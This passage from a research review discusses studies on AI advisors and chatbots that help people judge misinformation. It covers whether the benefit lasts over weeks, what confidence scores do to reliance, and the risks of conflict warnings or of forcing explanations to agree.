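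Participants most liked the phrasing that surrounded the evidence with loosely related context, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Their confidence rose with all eight phrasings, including the questions.

In *LLM-Mediated XAI Explanations*, Grimm, Rubart and colleagues (2026) tested an AI advisor for people judging social media posts. The advisor uses a language model to combine the output of several explanation tools into a short, plain-language summary, which readers can expand for more detail. The researchers ran a quantitative and a qualitative study, and report that the advisor helped people decide faster and supported critical inspection without causing overreliance.

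This fits the idea that a quick explanation is safer when readers can see the detail behind it. But the extra detail in this system comes from AI tools, so it may explain a judgement without supplying independent evidence about the post. People also rarely used the advisor's chat function, because they saw no clear benefit and feared it would confuse them. A tool that relies on readers to ask questions may therefore do little for those who don't ask any.

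### Whether the benefit lasts

People who get help from an AI might learn to judge claims better by themselves, or they might come to depend on the help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake. Each item combined a headline with an image, and AI had generated the fake ones.

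Participants then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web. It presented evidence, tried to persuade them of the right answer if they were wrong, and supported their view if they were right. They judged the items again and then judged new ones without help. The researchers had removed items that the chatbot misclassified, so the experiment measures the effect of an AI that is reliably right.

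| Percentage points | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after discussing the items with the AI | +22.4 | +15.3 | +26.1 |
| Unaided accuracy at the start of the session, compared with week 0 | 0 | +3.4 | −6.8 |

The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21.3 points, but they did not get better at judging items without it. Their unaided accuracy at the start of the session was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, though this decline could be due to chance (p = .127). Their unaided accuracy on new items at the end of the session fell by 15.3 points over the same period (p < .001).

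Rani and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have become more persuasive over time, because the gain was largest in week 4. But adding the two rows of the table shows that accuracy with the AI was three or four points lower in weeks 2 and 4 than in week 0. This suggests that the gain in week 4 was large because people started from a lower level.

Accuracy on new items declined almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Their accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while their accuracy on real ones barely changed.

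It is unclear whether the chatbot caused this decline, because the study had no control group doing the same tasks without it. Participants judged the new items at the end of a 40-minute session and may have become more tired or bored with each visit. The items also changed between sessions, so the later fakes may have been harder to spot. The study is stronger evidence that a month of occasional AI help did not teach people to spot fakes than that it made them worse at it.

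The results with ED2D were more encouraging, since people who had read its correct explanations then scored nine points higher on new claims than a control group. But people took that test straight after the main task, so it does not show that the benefit lasted.

Rani and colleagues also looked for conversational habits that might help people learn. People were better at spotting fakes unaided when the chatbot had asked more guiding questions (r = 0.46), and worse when it had given the answer at the start (r = −0.31). These correlations come from an exploratory search through 21 habits. The chatbot also adapted to what people wrote, so people who were already good at spotting fakes may have prompted more questions. If questions help people learn, they may also make them less accurate on the claim they are currently judging, as Sabouri and colleagues' results suggest.

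### Gong and colleagues' design proposals

Gong and colleagues propose that when explanations conflict, a system could warn people in advance, prompt them to compare the explanations, show confidence scores, or make the explanations agree. Researchers have tested confidence scores directly, but the evidence on the other proposals comes from experiments on similar measures.

Confidence scores influence how people use an AI's answers. Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low, although certainty was unrelated to correctness in that experiment. In the LSAT experiment, showing the AI's probabilities made people 7.5 points less likely to agree with correct answers and 7.5 points more likely to recover from wrong ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed (47.0% with probabilities and 48.5% without). The scores made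 people more cautious in general, which is useful only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

The closest test of a conflict warning is Mishra and colleagues' experiment with used cars, in which seeing that two AI assessments conflicted made almost no difference to people's decisions. A warning could also direct attention to the wrong claims. In Gong and colleagues' full collection, GPT-4o's verdict was usually right where a conflict warning would have appeared and usually wrong where it would not have.

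Sabouri and colleagues tested a phrasing that raised competing interpretations of the evidence, which is the closest evidence on prompting people to compare explanations. The phrasing did not significantly improve accuracy (p = .064), and participants liked it least. Prompting people to compare two full explanations might work better, particularly if the explanations cited evidence, unlike those in Gong and colleagues' study.

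Forcing explanations to agree is the riskiest proposal, and Gong and colleagues themselves warn that it could make a system's judgements look more certain than they should. Suppose content and social explanations are each correct for 70% of claims, with independent errors. When they agree without intervention, both are correct 84% of the time (0.49 ÷ 0.58). If the system instead rewrites the social explanation to match the content explanation, they always agree but are correct only 70% of the time. A reader who treats them as independent would be 84% confident when only 70% confidence was justified.

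Forcing explanations to agree could still raise average accuracy. Suppose a system rewrote every conflicting pair to support its final verdict, and people followed the new pairs 85% of the time, whether the verdict was right or wrong. If the verdict was right for more than about 65% of those claims, people would do better than the 61% accuracy they achieved with conflicting explanations in Gong and colleagues' first experiment. But when the verdict was wrong, only 15% of people would judge the claim correctly, and people would no longer see the disagreement that might have made them look for evidence.

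Gong and colleagues did not test pairs that a system had rewritten to agree, so the size of either effect is unknown.
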